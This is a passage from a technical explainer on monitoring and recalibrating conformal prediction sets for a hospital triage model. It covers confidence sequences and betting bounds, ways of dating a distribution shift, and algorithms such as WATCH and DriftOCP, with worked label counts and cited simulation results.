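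Part of the difference comes from allowing unlimited checks of the data. The rest comes from the formula, which assigns every case a variance of 0.25, the same as a coin toss, although a 10% miss rate has a variance of only 0.09. Fang also gives a margin that adapts to the observed variance, but it includes a fixed allowance of more than 11 misses. For 50 misses in 500 cases it gives 18.3%, and at this miss rate it becomes the tighter of the two only after more than 3,000 cases.

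| Labelled cases, 10% of them misses | Days of labels | Upper bound on the average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 25.8% |
| 500 | 25 | 16.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 14.4% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 13.2% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 12.1% |

Like a simple count of misses, the bound extends to unlabelled patients only if the hospital reviews a random sample, and it leaves out the latest two weeks. The bound remains valid when labels arrive late, provided the hospital adds cases in the order of the visits.

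### The number of labels needed to certify a miss rate

An ideal bettor needs fewer cases than this formula gives. To rule out a 20% miss rate when the true rate is 10%, the bettor halves the wealth after each miss and multiplies it by 1.125 after each covered case. The game is fair if the miss rate is 20%, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1, and unfavourable if the rate is higher. A wealth of 20 is therefore evidence that the rate is below 20%.

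At a true rate of 10%, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.0367 per case, so the bettor needs about (ln 20)/0.0367, or 82, cases. The table gives the number of cases needed for other levels, and the number at which the normal mixture bound falls below each level if exactly 10% of cases are misses. The day counts include the 14-day wait.

| Miss rate to rule out | Ideal bettor, cases | Days | Normal mixture bound, cases | Days |
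|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | 18 | 210 | 25 |
| 15% | 275 | 28 | 780 | 53 |
| 12% | 1,500 | 89 | 5,600 | 294 |

The ideal bettor's numbers are slightly higher than the 67, 245 and 1,425 for detecting a rise to the same rates. The two gates therefore need similar amounts of evidence. While the hospital collects it, nurses may be using failing sets under the silence gate, or working without good ones under the reversed gate.

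The bettor's result also holds if the miss rate changes, as long as the bet stays the same. In the example, each case multiplies the wealth by 1.125 − 0.625ν on average, where ν is the true miss rate for that case. If the true rates average 20% or more, the product of these factors is at most 1, because unequal positive numbers have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average. A wealth of 20 is then as improbable as in a fair game.

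This argument fails when the bets adapt to past results. A bettor could stake a lot in good periods and nothing in bad ones, and get rich even though the average miss rate was too high. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, therefore uses adaptive betting bounds only when all cases share the same average loss. When the average loss can change, the paper uses a different kind of bound that adapts to the observed variance.

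The tolerated miss rate has to exceed the true rate by a useful margin. If an unlucky calibration set has produced a true rate of 12%, ruling out 15% takes about 800 cases instead of 275. Li and Zhu prove that no method can reliably certify a rate exactly at the limit. A method that wrongly certifies rates just above the limit at most 5% of the time also certifies a rate at the limit at most 5% of the time, because no finite number of cases can separate the two. They certified a procedure exactly at its limit in only one of 1,000 simulated runs of 3,000 observations each. A hospital that aims for a 10% miss rate and demands proof that the rate is at most 10% should expect its gate to stay closed.

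### Keeping the average below the target by enlarging the sets

Fang avoids an all-or-nothing gate by changing the size of the sets as evidence comes in. The method builds on adaptive conformal inference, which after t cases with S misses uses the miscoverage level

α + γ(αt − S),

where γ is a step size. The product αt is the number of misses allowed so far. If S exceeds it, the level drops below α and the sets grow. This brings the observed misses close to the allowance, but they can exceed it before the level reacts, and the true average can be higher than the observed one.

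Fang's first algorithm controls the running average, which covers all cases since launch, by using the level

α + γ(αt − S_c − B).

S_c, the certified sum of misses, is the observed number plus the margin from a confidence sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is never below the sum of the true miss rates. B is a buffer of at least α/γ − α + c, where c is the most that the certified sum can rise in one step. This buffer ensures that whenever the level is positive, the next set can miss without pushing the certified sum over the allowance.

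When the level is zero or negative, the algorithm issues the whole outcome space, which in the hospital would be all five urgency levels. This set cannot miss, so the allowance grows while the certified sum stays the same, and eventually the algorithm can issue an informative set again.

Any procedure with this guarantee has to start this way. During the first nine cases, a single certain miss would put the average above 10%, and no informative set is safe because nobody can rule out a shift at the next case. With the normal mixture margin and the smallest buffer, Fang's algorithm would issue all five levels for the first 108 cases. In the long run, the observed miss rate settles at roughly the target minus the margin, which after 5,000 cases would be about 7.9% instead of 10%.

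Fang simulated a time series of 10,000 cases with abrupt shifts after cases 4,000 and 7,000, aiming for 5% misses with an error probability of 5%. Fang recorded the peak of the true running average in each of 500 runs. The table gives the median peak, the share of cases for which the method returned the whole real line as its interval, and the median width of the other intervals after the second shift.

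| Method | Median peak of the average miss rate | Whole line, cases 1–4,000 | Whole line, after case 7,000 | Median width after case 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 13.16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 5.9% | 0% | 2% | 14.75 |
| Fang, variance-adaptive margin | 3.9% | 16% | 3% | 15.07 |
| Fang, normal mixture margin | 3.4% | 15% | 3% | 15.42 |

Fang's algorithm kept the true average below 5% in every run. With the variance-adaptive margin, its intervals after the second shift were only about 2% wider than those of adaptive conformal inference. Most of the loss of precision came at the beginning, when the algorithm often had to output the whole real line as its interval.

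Like OnlineSCI, this algorithm needs the correct answer for each case before it produces the next prediction set, so the hospital could not run it without changes. But the hospital could use the confidence sequence to judge a fixed threshold.

### Recent failures that a long average hides

A running average becomes less sensitive to change as it covers more cases. Suppose the hospital has recorded 730 misses in 7,300 labelled cases over a year, a rate of 10%, and the miss rate then jumps to 40%. The normal mixture bound starts at 11.8% and needs another 45 days of labels to pass 15%. With the two-week wait, the gate closes 59 days after the jump. By then, patients have received about 3,500 more sets that miss than they would have at a 10% miss rate.

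Fang's second algorithm controls a rolling average over the most recent cases. The true sum over a window is the sum up to its end minus the sum up to its start, so the algorithm needs an upper bound on the sum up to the end and a lower bound on the sum up to the start. The margins on both bounds keep growing with the total number of cases. Before issuing an informative set, the algorithm checks that a miss would not put any later window containing that case over its allowance.

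This works for windows that grow with the record. When the window covered the latest half of all cases, the median peak of the true rolling average was 2.5%, and the algorithm issued the whole line for 46% of the first 4,000 cases and 7% of those after the second shift. With a fixed window of 500 cases, it issued the whole line 96% of the time. A 5% target allows only 25 misses in such a window, and the margins alone add up to more than that. Fang concludes that a useful guarantee for a fixed window requires a limited monitoring period.

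The hospital could set such a limit by certifying one year at a time. A year gives it 7,300 labels, or about 15 blocks of 500. If it allots each block a fifteenth of the 5% error budget, a block with 50 misses has an ordinary binomial bound of about 14.2% on its miss rate. All 15 bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. The bounds require independent cases but allow the miss rate to vary within a block. If the miss rate jumped to 40%, the gate would close no later than the end of the first full block after the jump.

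### Methods that track the miss rate directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed tracking harm instead of distribution shifts. Their monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the running average loss after deployment exceeds an upper bound on the loss before deployment by more than a tolerance. The loss can be any bounded quantity, including misses. The method assumes that cases are independent but lets their distribution drift, and it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

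In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas built prediction sets for small photographs, with a target miss rate of 10%. They used 1,000 images to choose the threshold, another 1,000 to estimate the miss rate before deployment, and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They then added fog at three strengths. Only the strongest fog consistently raised the miss rate enough to trigger an alarm. With a 5% target, which made the sets larger, fog raised the miss rate less.

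A hospital using this monitor still takes silence as good news, but it can require positive evidence of coverage by comparing the upper bound after deployment with a limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that users can set a fixed limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%, instead of a maximum loss relative to the old data. With a fixed limit, the hospital does not need to know its miss rate before launch.

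*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the true risk has exceeded the limit at any single time, even if the average has stayed below it. After each case, the test multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is the loss, ε is the limit and λ is a bet chosen from past results. The false-alarm guarantee does not require independent cases.

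In one test, a classifier was trained on 11 years of satellite images, and the method monitored its prediction sets over the next five. With ε and the error probability both set at 10%, the miss rate fell slightly in the second year and then rose sharply. In a second test, a model trained on data from a healthy naval gas turbine gradually failed as the compressor wore out. In both tests, the method had the shortest delays among the monitors with a false-alarm guarantee. A simple running average of misses reacted sooner but raised false alarms.

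Reversing this test is less useful when the distribution changes. Timans and colleagues describe a version whose wealth grows when losses are below ε, using 1 + λ(ε − z). If all cases are independent draws from one distribution, a wealth of 20 permanently certifies that the risk is below ε. If the risk can change, the same wealth certifies only that the risk was below ε at some time, because the bets adapt to past results. So although this test is more sensitive for raising alarms, it gives a weaker certificate than a confidence sequence for the average.

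Timans and colleagues also run a separate test for each of many possible thresholds. The 10% limit on false alarms applies to each threshold over time, not to all thresholds together. A hospital that used the tests to choose the best-looking threshold each day would need a further correction.

### Controlling every set when the distribution is stable

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee than a limit on an average. Its method updates the threshold as calibration cases accumulate, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of these thresholds have true miss rates of at most α. The guarantee also requires stronger assumptions, namely that the calibration cases and future patients are independent draws from the same distribution.

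The method chooses the smallest threshold at which the proportion of misses among the calibration cases is at most α − γₙ, where γₙ is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of cases n grows. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the margin exceeds α when there are fewer than 66 calibration cases, so every prediction set has to contain every possible answer.

The hospital already has 1,000 cases at launch and can specify in advance that it needs no earlier sets. The margin is then 2.6 percentage points, and the threshold is the 926th smallest score. The standard method uses the 901st, and 95% confidence for one calibration set alone would require the 916th. Going ten places higher extends that confidence to every later recalibration, as long as the distribution stays the same.

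Hultberg and colleagues prove that if the margin shrank much faster than theirs, as it does in the standard method, the true miss rate would almost surely exceed α at some point if recalibration continued forever. In a test on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, their method needed only modestly more calibration cases to match the average set size of the weaker methods.

If the new patients come from a different distribution, the method needs the ratio of the new distribution to the old one at every calibration case. Hultberg and colleagues assume that the user knows these ratios exactly and leave the effect of errors in them as an open problem.

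The method therefore protects against an unlucky calibration set, while the reversed gate checks for shifts in the patients. Combining them can also reduce the number of labelled cases needed. If the stricter threshold lowers the true miss rate to 7.4%, an ideal bettor can rule out a 15% miss rate with about 110 labelled cases instead of 275.

### When labels are scarce

A shortage of labels is no reason to trust a silence gate instead of the reversed gate. The most practical objection to the reversed gate is that many hospitals would wait months for it to open. With two labels a day, ruling out 15% would take about 138 days of reviews plus the two-week wait. But a monitor receiving labels at the same rate would need about 123 days to detect a rise to 15%, so its silence before then would be weak evidence.

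The same problem arises for groups of patients. Li and Zhu's method can track a separate average for each group, but it can't certify anything about a group without labels from that group. If a tenth of patients are children, even an ideal bettor needs 41 days of reviews to rule out a 20% miss rate among the children.

A hospital can speed this up by doing more of its reviews early. With 100 reviews a day, it could collect 275 cases in three days and be ready to open the gate 17 days after launch. It could also start with larger sets that aim for a 5% miss rate, in which case an ideal bettor needs about 59 cases to rule out a 15% miss rate. Nurses would have more urgency levels to choose from in each set, but they could start using the sets much sooner.

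Unlabelled patients can provide some of the missing evidence. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to predict the missing labels. The hospital's estimate would be

predicted miss rate among unlabelled patients + (observed − predicted miss rate among labelled patients).

The second part corrects the model's errors. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, provided that the labelled and unlabelled patients come from the same distribution at each step. A weight chosen from past data reduces the influence of predictions that have not helped.

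Zhang and colleagues tested this with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and a total error probability of 25%. In the image task, the true average loss crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 using labels alone. In a question-answering test of a language model, the loss crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. An existing method that used no labels after deployment raised no alarm during the image test.

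These gains are useful but modest. For the hospital, with 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled patients a day, the variance of the estimate under the best weight is 1 − 0.9r² times the variance with labels alone, where r is the correlation between real and predicted misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 labels would give the same precision as about 26 labels alone, and with a correlation of 0.8, about 47. The bounds improve somewhat less because adding predictions widens the range of possible estimates, and Zhang and colleagues show that weak predictions can even slow detection. Their monitor uses a lower bound to raise alarms, but the underlying inequality is two-sided, so the same data can provide the upper bound that the reversed gate requires.

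### How a certificate should age

A confidence sequence describes past patients and does not loosen when labels stop arriving. If the review programme ended after a good year, the last bound would stay at 11.8%, and a gate based on it would stay open indefinitely. The hospital therefore has to decide how quickly to discount old evidence.

The most cautious rule counts every patient since the last label as a miss, as Fang's algorithm does for the next case. Suppose the latest block of 500 labels represents 5,000 patients and bounds their miss rate at 14.2%, and 2,800 more patients have arrived since. The average miss rate over all 7,800 is then at most (0.142 × 5,000 + 2,800)/7,800, or 45%. This rule requires no further assumption about the recent patients, but it would keep the gate closed permanently.

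A more useful rule needs a limit on how fast conditions can get worse. Suppose the hospital is willing to assume that the miss rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a day. Today's rate is then at most

average rate in the block + 0.1 points × average age of its labelled cases in days.

The cases in the latest complete block are between 14 and 38 days old and average 26 days. The bound for today's patients is therefore 14.2% plus 2.6 points, or 16.8%. A gate would be open if its tolerated level were 20% but closed if it were 15%. If no new labels arrived, the bound would rise by 0.1 points each day, and the 20% gate would close after 32 days.

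Abrupt changes break this assumption. If they happen about once every two years, there is roughly a 5% chance that one has occurred since the block began. To allow for this, the hospital could add 5 points to the risk it quotes, bringing it to about 22%. A gate set at 20% would then also close. For a change with a known date, such as a software update, the hospital can let the certificate expire that day and start collecting evidence again.

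## Recalibrating after an alarm

After an alarm, the hospital can no longer rely on the calibration, but 200 patients still arrive every day, so the nurses need a fallback that same day. The hospital then has to find the cause, choose cases for a new calibration, compute a new threshold and restart the monitor. Choosing the cases is difficult because an alarm is evidence that the data changed, but it doesn't show when.

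### A fallback for the first weeks

Some alarms are false, so the fallback has to be acceptable even when no shift has occurred. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, 200 had a shift. A monitor with a power of 0.3 raises 60 correct alarms and up to 40 false ones. With a power of 0.95, it raises 190 correct alarms, and about one alarm in six is false.

The safest fallback is to show all five urgency levels, which amounts to triage without the model. A less drastic option is to widen the sets. Raising the threshold from the 901st to the 991st smallest calibration score lowers the target miss rate from 10% to 1%. How much this helps depends on the shift. If misses have risen from 10% to 20% because cases the model already handled poorly are now twice as common, the wider sets miss about 2% of the time. But if a new infection affects 15% of patients, and the model gives their true level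 almost no probability, even the wider sets miss nearly all of those patients.

Abstention and human review work best once the hospital knows which patients the shift affects. It could then, for example, withhold the prediction sets for one clinic's referrals and have a senior clinician assess those patients.

The labels that set off the alarm tend to overstate the miss rate. On the day of the alarm, the hospital is still waiting for the labels of 280 patients whom it drew for review in the previous two weeks. These labels are better evidence because they had no influence on the alarm. If the miss rate has risen to 40%, the labels that arrive in the first three days should include about 24 misses instead of six.

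### Finding the cause with two monitors

The right repair depends on what changed. If a software update scrambled a field in the patient records, the hospital can restore the field and return to the old calibration. If the patients have changed, it has to adjust the calibration. The change may be a covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, as when the population gets older, or a concept shift, where that relation changes, as when a microbial strain appears that is especially severe in children.

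WATCH, the monitoring method of Prinster and colleagues, distinguishes these by running two monitors. One uses only the inputs and scores each case by its distance from its nearest neighbour. The other uses labelled scores and starts reweighting the old cases once the input monitor detects a change.

| Input monitor | Monitor of labelled scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | silent | mild covariate shift, which reweighting can handle |
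| alarm | alarm | covariate shift too severe for reweighting |
| silent | alarm | concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues simulated all three situations with data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health spending. In each situation, the two monitors' results, averaged over 200 runs, followed the expected pattern.

The diagnosis of a concept shift relies on the input monitor staying silent, so it is unreliable if that monitor has little power to detect a covariate shift. The table also has no row for a covariate shift and a concept shift that happen together. If the new strain brings in more children and also makes them sicker, both monitors raise alarms, and the hospital would diagnose a severe covariate shift.

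### Reweighting the old cases

After a covariate shift, the old calibration cases are still useful because the model errs as often as before on any given kind of patient, and only the proportions of each kind have changed. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration case by the ratio of how common its inputs are now to how common they were before. The p-value of a new case is then the share of the total weight, rather than the share of cases, that belongs to higher scores, with ties still broken at random. The prediction set contains every level whose weighted p-value exceeds α.

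Suppose the share of the hospital's patients who are over 75 rises from 20% to 40%. The old threshold misses 22% of them and 7% of everyone else, so the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 13%. The hospital gives each of its 200 older calibration cases a weight of 2 and each of the other 800 a weight of 0.75. It then raises the threshold until the cases above it carry about 10% of the total weight.

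Reweighting makes the calibration less precise. A common measure of the loss is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives the equivalent number of equally weighted cases. The 1,000 cases in the example are equivalent to 800. If patients over 75 rose to 80% of new patients, the same 1,000 cases would be equivalent to only about 310. Reweighting cannot correct the calibration for kinds of patients that the calibration set does not contain.

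The main advantage is speed, because the weights depend only on the inputs, which the hospital has for all 200 daily patients without waiting for labels. WATCH estimates the weights by training a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from old ones, and it updates the classifier as cases arrive.

In one test on the health survey, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people so that the coverage of the old prediction intervals rose above the 90% target. An ordinary conformal test martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage at the target and raised no alarm. In a test on photographs, they brightened more of the images, and more strongly, with each run. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm in the mildest run, while WATCH did so only in the most severe.

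Reweighting does not speed up the detection of concept shifts. On three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect one, about the same as the ordinary martingale. A betting test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the miss rate directly took 537 to 803 cases with the same 1% limit on false alarms. When the whole distribution of scores shifts, the ranks provide much more information than the misses alone.

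The quality of the weights depends on the classifier. In one simulation, no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones, so logistic regression estimated the weights badly. Coverage rose well above the target and WATCH raised an alarm. A neural network adapted to the same data without triggering an alarm. Bad weights can also push coverage below the target.

The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are right, which would make the bets fair. While preparing the fifth version, Prinster and colleagues reviewed the theory with Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, and found that this claim is false. Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they are equal, the third is also a fair coin toss, and if they differ, the third repeats the second. Each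 p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who stakes ε = −1 only then gains 8.3% on average, even though the weights are exactly right. Ville's inequality therefore no longer limits false alarms.

The missing assumption, which the paper calls bag sufficiency, is that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. A hospital that diverts ambulances after a run of urgent patients would violate it. Independent cases satisfy it, and the hypothesis that WATCH tests includes independence, so the experiments are still valid.

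Once reweighting begins, WATCH uses a fixed reference set, so its p-values are no longer independent. The strict limit on false alarms then applies directly only to the first reweighted case. Prinster and colleagues propose drawing a new calibration set for every case, or assuming that the existing one represents the old distribution exactly. A hospital with 1,000 cases can do neither, so it should consider that an alarm from WATCH may be due to an unlucky calibration set.

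### Dating the shift

After a concept shift, or a covariate shift too severe for reweighting, the hospital needs to recalibrate on cases from after the shift. The latest few hundred labelled cases mix these with older ones. Suppose the miss rate rises to 20% and the alarm comes after 74 new labelled cases, so the latest 500 include 426 old ones. If the scores of misses and of covered cases keep their old distributions, a threshold computed from these 500 lowers the miss rate only to about 17%.

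*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to narrow down when the distribution changed without knowing the old or the new distribution. Let T be the position, in order of arrival, of the first labelled case from the new distribution. For each t up to the alarm, the method tests in two ways whether T = t.

The forward test starts a new martingale at case t and ranks each later case only against the cases from t onwards. If the shift happened at t, all these cases are new and exchangeable, so the wealth rarely grows large. If the shift came later, the cases are a mixture of old and new, and the wealth tends to grow. The test therefore rules out dates that are too early. The remaining dates form the lower set, and the hospital can treat every case before the earliest date in that set as old.

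The backward test starts at case t − 1 and moves back in time. If t is the true date of the shift, the test covers only old cases. If the shift came before t, the cases are again a mixture of old and new, which lets the test rule out dates that are too late. The remaining dates form the upper set, and the hospital can treat every case after the latest date in that set as new.

Each test rules out a date t when its wealth exceeds 1/(0.05r), where r is a lower estimate of the probability that the monitor would still be silent at t if nothing had shifted. If the monitor's false-alarm probability is at most 5%, r can be 0.95, which puts the threshold at about 21. By Ville's inequality, each test then wrongly rules out the true date with probability at most 0.05 × 0.95. The probability of no false alarm before the shift is at least 0.95, so dividing by 0.95, as in the bound on P(miss | silence),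 gives an error probability of at most 5% per test, given that the alarm did not come before the shift. Under the same condition, the dates that neither test rules out include the true one with probability at least 90%.

If a monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the hospital can drop the condition that the alarm is real and still claim 85.5% coverage (0.9 × 0.95). Saha and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* that no such claim is possible for a monitor that is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, such as one that measures growth from the lowest point reached so far. The method considers only dates up to the alarm, so if the shift comes late enough, such a monitor has almost certainly alarmed before it and the true date is not among the candidates. The conditional guarantee still holds, but the hospital has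 to judge separately whether the alarm was real.

Both guarantees assume a single abrupt change, with exchangeable cases on each side of it. The old cases need not be independent of the new ones.

In simulations where a normal distribution shifted by two standard deviations at case 500, the sets contained the true date of the shift in 93% of runs and held an average of about 11 dates. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average was 26. These averages leave out runs with fewer than about 30 cases between the shift and the alarm. In another experiment, red wines replaced white ones from case 400. The 90% lower set began at case 387, so a winery could have released the first 386 bottles as white.

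Dating a shift precisely takes more evidence than raising an alarm. The bell-curve simulations used an alarm threshold of 50,000, while the hospital uses 20. In a version with the shift at case 4,500, raising the threshold from 90,000 to 450,000 delayed the alarm from 46 to 58 new cases on average but shrank the sets of possible dates from 131 to nine. Part of the difference arises because the average at the higher threshold includes only runs with at least 51 new cases, while the average at the lower threshold includes those with at least 34.

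The hospital's monitor stops as soon as it has enough evidence that something changed, so the data at that point contain little evidence about when the change happened. In the example with 74 new cases, even an ideal bettor could on average rule out only dates more than about 950 cases too early, or almost seven weeks of labels. The bettor could not certify any of the 74 as new, because ruling out a date that is too late takes about 90 new cases. But the guarantee holds for any stopping rule, so the hospital can wait for the 280 outstanding labels before it applies the method. The lower set would then extend only about 85 cases, or four days, before the shift.

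### Using only cases from after the alarm

A simpler choice is to recalibrate using only patients who came after the last case the monitor saw. If the alarm was real and the new conditions are stable, these patients all come from the new distribution, so the hospital does not need to estimate when the shift began. They also avoid the selection effect in the cases leading up to an alarm. If the alarm was false, they still come from the old distribution, so recalibrating on them reduces precision but does not bias the coverage.

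In the example, this gives the hospital 280 new cases within two weeks of the alarm. At that point, the upper set would certify only about 260 of the hospital's 354 new cases. Dating the shift is more useful when the alarm comes late. After a quiet year, a restarting bettor needs about 375 labelled cases to detect a rise to 20%. With the upper set, the hospital could then use about 290 of them to recalibrate on the day of the alarm.

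If the calibration set has fewer than nine cases, the rank ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉ is larger than n, so every prediction set has to contain all five levels. With nine or more cases, the standard deviation of realised coverage is about 0.3/√n, so coverage varies more when the calibration set is small.

| New labelled cases | Days of labels | Threshold | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance that it is below 85% |
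|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | highest score | 0.09 | 23% |
| 50 | 3 | 46th smallest | 0.04 | 11% |
| 200 | 10 | 181st smallest | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 901st smallest | 0.01 | almost zero |

A hospital that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage needs at least 29 cases, and with 29 it has to use the largest score as its threshold. With 50 cases it needs the 49th smallest score, and with 200 the 188th.

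A better method could not change this by much. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that, for methods whose prediction sets consist of a bounded number of intervals, the worst-case average coverage error shrinks no faster than 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

Recalibrating too early can make the threshold less accurate. If the miss rate has risen only to 12%, the old threshold is off by two percentage points, while one set from 50 new cases is typically off by about four. With 200 new cases, the two are about equally accurate. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, a threshold set from 50 new cases is already clearly better than the old one. A cautious hospital could use the higher of the two thresholds until it has a few hundred new cases.

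### Automatic recalibration with DriftOCP

Liang and colleagues also present DriftOCP, an algorithm that recalibrates repeatedly and never tries to date a shift.

1. It divides the cases into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, and keeps the threshold fixed within each round.
2. After every case, it examines all blocks of consecutive cases in the current round that end with that case. For a block of L cases with M misses, it computes |M − 0.1L|/√L. The largest of these values is the scan statistic.
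3. If the scan statistic exceeds a limit σ, the algorithm restarts with a round of three cases, for which it keeps the current threshold.
4. If a round ends without a restart, the algorithm computes the next threshold from that round's scores alone.

Examining all blocks matters when the miss rate rises and falls, because the rate measured from the start of the round could still average 10%.

Liang and colleagues measure performance by regret. For each case, they take the distance between the true coverage, given all earlier data, and the 90% target. Regret is the expected sum of these distances. A method that shows all five levels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise has perfect average coverage, but its coverage for each case misses the target by 18 percentage points on average.

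With N abrupt shifts in T cases, the regret of DriftOCP is at most of order

√((N + 1)T),

apart from logarithmic factors. The N + 1 stable stretches have about T/(N + 1) cases each. Within a stretch, the error after m cases is about 1/√m, and these errors add up to about √(T/(N + 1)). Multiplying by the number of stretches gives the bound. Liang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that sets its threshold from past scores can do better in the worst case, except by constant and logarithmic factors. Three shifts a year instead of none double this bound.

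For gradual drift, the corresponding bound is √T + K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where K adds up the changes in the score distribution from each case to the next. The second term reflects a compromise between using too few cases and using cases that are too old. For example, if the hospital's miss rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, calibrating on about the latest 330 labelled cases minimizes the sum of the sampling error and the average error from outdated cases. The two-week wait for labels adds another 1.4 points of error, however many cases the hospital uses.

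The proof relies on a limit σ that is far too high for practical use. It equals 24√(ln 4s), where s is the step at which the current round began, so it is about 69 for a round that began at step 1,000. If every set in a block misses, the block's value is 0.9√L, so even a total loss of coverage needs a block of about 5,900 cases to trigger a restart. Rounds that begin around step 1,000 are too short to contain such a block. Counting from the first case, the algorithm could not restart before about step 17,400, which is more than two years of the hospital's labels. Until then, it can adapt only by computing a new threshold at the end of each round.

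In their experiments, Liang and colleagues instead set σ to 4 and allowed no restart until the window held at least 10 cases. The regret bound does not cover this setting. A total loss of coverage then triggers a restart after 20 cases, but smaller shifts can go undetected for much longer. A block of 100 cases triggers a restart only if more than 50 of them miss. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the test statistic's average value reaches 4 only after about 1,600 cases, or 80 days of labels.

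The simulated shifts were much larger than this. In one setting, the noise suddenly quadrupled. The simulations covered 10,000 cases in each of four settings, including one without a shift. In each, DriftOCP had about the same regret as adaptive conformal inference with the best step size for that setting, which in practice nobody knows in advance.

Another version of DriftOCP also updates the model. It trains on all earlier cases, from before and after any shift, but calibrates only on the latest round. In simulations with abrupt changes in the inputs, it produced narrower intervals and steadier coverage than a fixed model. It can use the same cases for training and calibration because it refits the model for every candidate answer and assumes that no single case influences the model much. The hospital's split method does not allow this reuse.

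DriftOCP requires independent cases and needs each case's label before it forms the next prediction set, so the hospital could not run it unchanged. Its first steps after a restart would also be unsafe for patients. It keeps the failing threshold for three cases and then calibrates on only those three. Even a threshold set at the highest of three scores misses the true label in one case out of four on average. The hospital would do better to use its fallback during those steps.

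### Restarting the monitor

Once the hospital has a new threshold, it resets the monitor's wealth to 1 and empties the pool. If the original 1,000 cases stayed in the pool, the monitor would detect the same shift again. The new calibration cases can start the new pool, but the monitor is worse at detecting shifts when the pool is small. If the hospital restarts with 200 cases and another shift follows immediately, a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 100 labelled cases to detect, compared with 74 for the original pool. For a rise to 15%, the average log wealth levels off at about 2.4, below the 3.0 needed for an alarm. With 280 cases, the average would reach 3.0, but only after about 2,000 more labels.

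A monitor that tests the miss rate directly against 10% needs no pool and avoids this weakness.

Each restart brings its own chance of a false alarm, so the original 5% limit no longer covers the whole life of the system. Prinster and colleagues also tested a version of WATCH designed for repeated restarts, which guarantees only that an average of at least 20,000 cases will pass before a false alarm. It detected concept shifts 12% to 18% sooner than the version with a 1% limit. The hospital could then date a shift only if the alarm was real.

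Before the nurses use the sets again, the hospital needs evidence that the new threshold works on cases it did not use to compute that threshold. With 200 cases for the calibration and about 275 to rule out a 15% miss rate, it would need 475 labels, which would take 24 days after the alarm. A higher threshold would shorten the wait but make the sets somewhat larger. If the hospital uses the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st, the expected miss rate falls to about 6.5%, and an ideal bettor typically needs about 86 cases to rule out 15%. The nurses could then use the sets again about 15 days after the alarm.

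## What trials of monitored and adaptive systems found

In a running system, the response to an alarm changes the predictions that the monitor checks next. A test on stored scores leaves out this feedback loop. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole loop on a forecasting system that keeps correcting itself. The monitor raised alarms on every record tested, and acting on those alarms often made the forecasts worse.

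### A forecaster monitored through its own errors

A model with fixed parameters forecasts the next 96 values of a series. An adapter corrects the forecast with a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 steps, and updates them from its errors as true values arrive. The monitor uses the same errors to compute a score, which is the sum of the 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance the adapter predicted. A conformal test martingale then bets on the ranks of the scores. When its wealth reaches 20, it raises an alarm and the adapter temporarily learns faster.

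Han and colleagues tested three frozen models on five public records, two of transformer temperature and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. They ran three versions of the monitored adapter without adding any corruption to the data, and repeated each combination of model, record and version three times with different random numbers. Each of the 135 runs raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. The adapter received all 96 true values straight after each forecast, which is impossible in deployment, but delaying them by 96 steps did not stop the alarms. Because the runs reuse the same five records, they are evidence about only those five.

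A higher threshold would not have helped. With a false-alarm budget of one in a million, the monitor still alarmed in all 90 runs that Han and colleagues rescored. The monitor ranked each score among only the latest 250 and reset its wealth after every alarm, which voids the usual guarantee, but these choices do not explain the alarms. A textbook martingale with a growing pool and no resets reached 20 in all 180 saved runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, it would have reached 20 in at most nine of those runs on average.

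Real records can contain real changes, so some of these alarms may be correct. Han and colleagues therefore used simulations in which nothing shifted.

### Labels that share 95 of their 96 values

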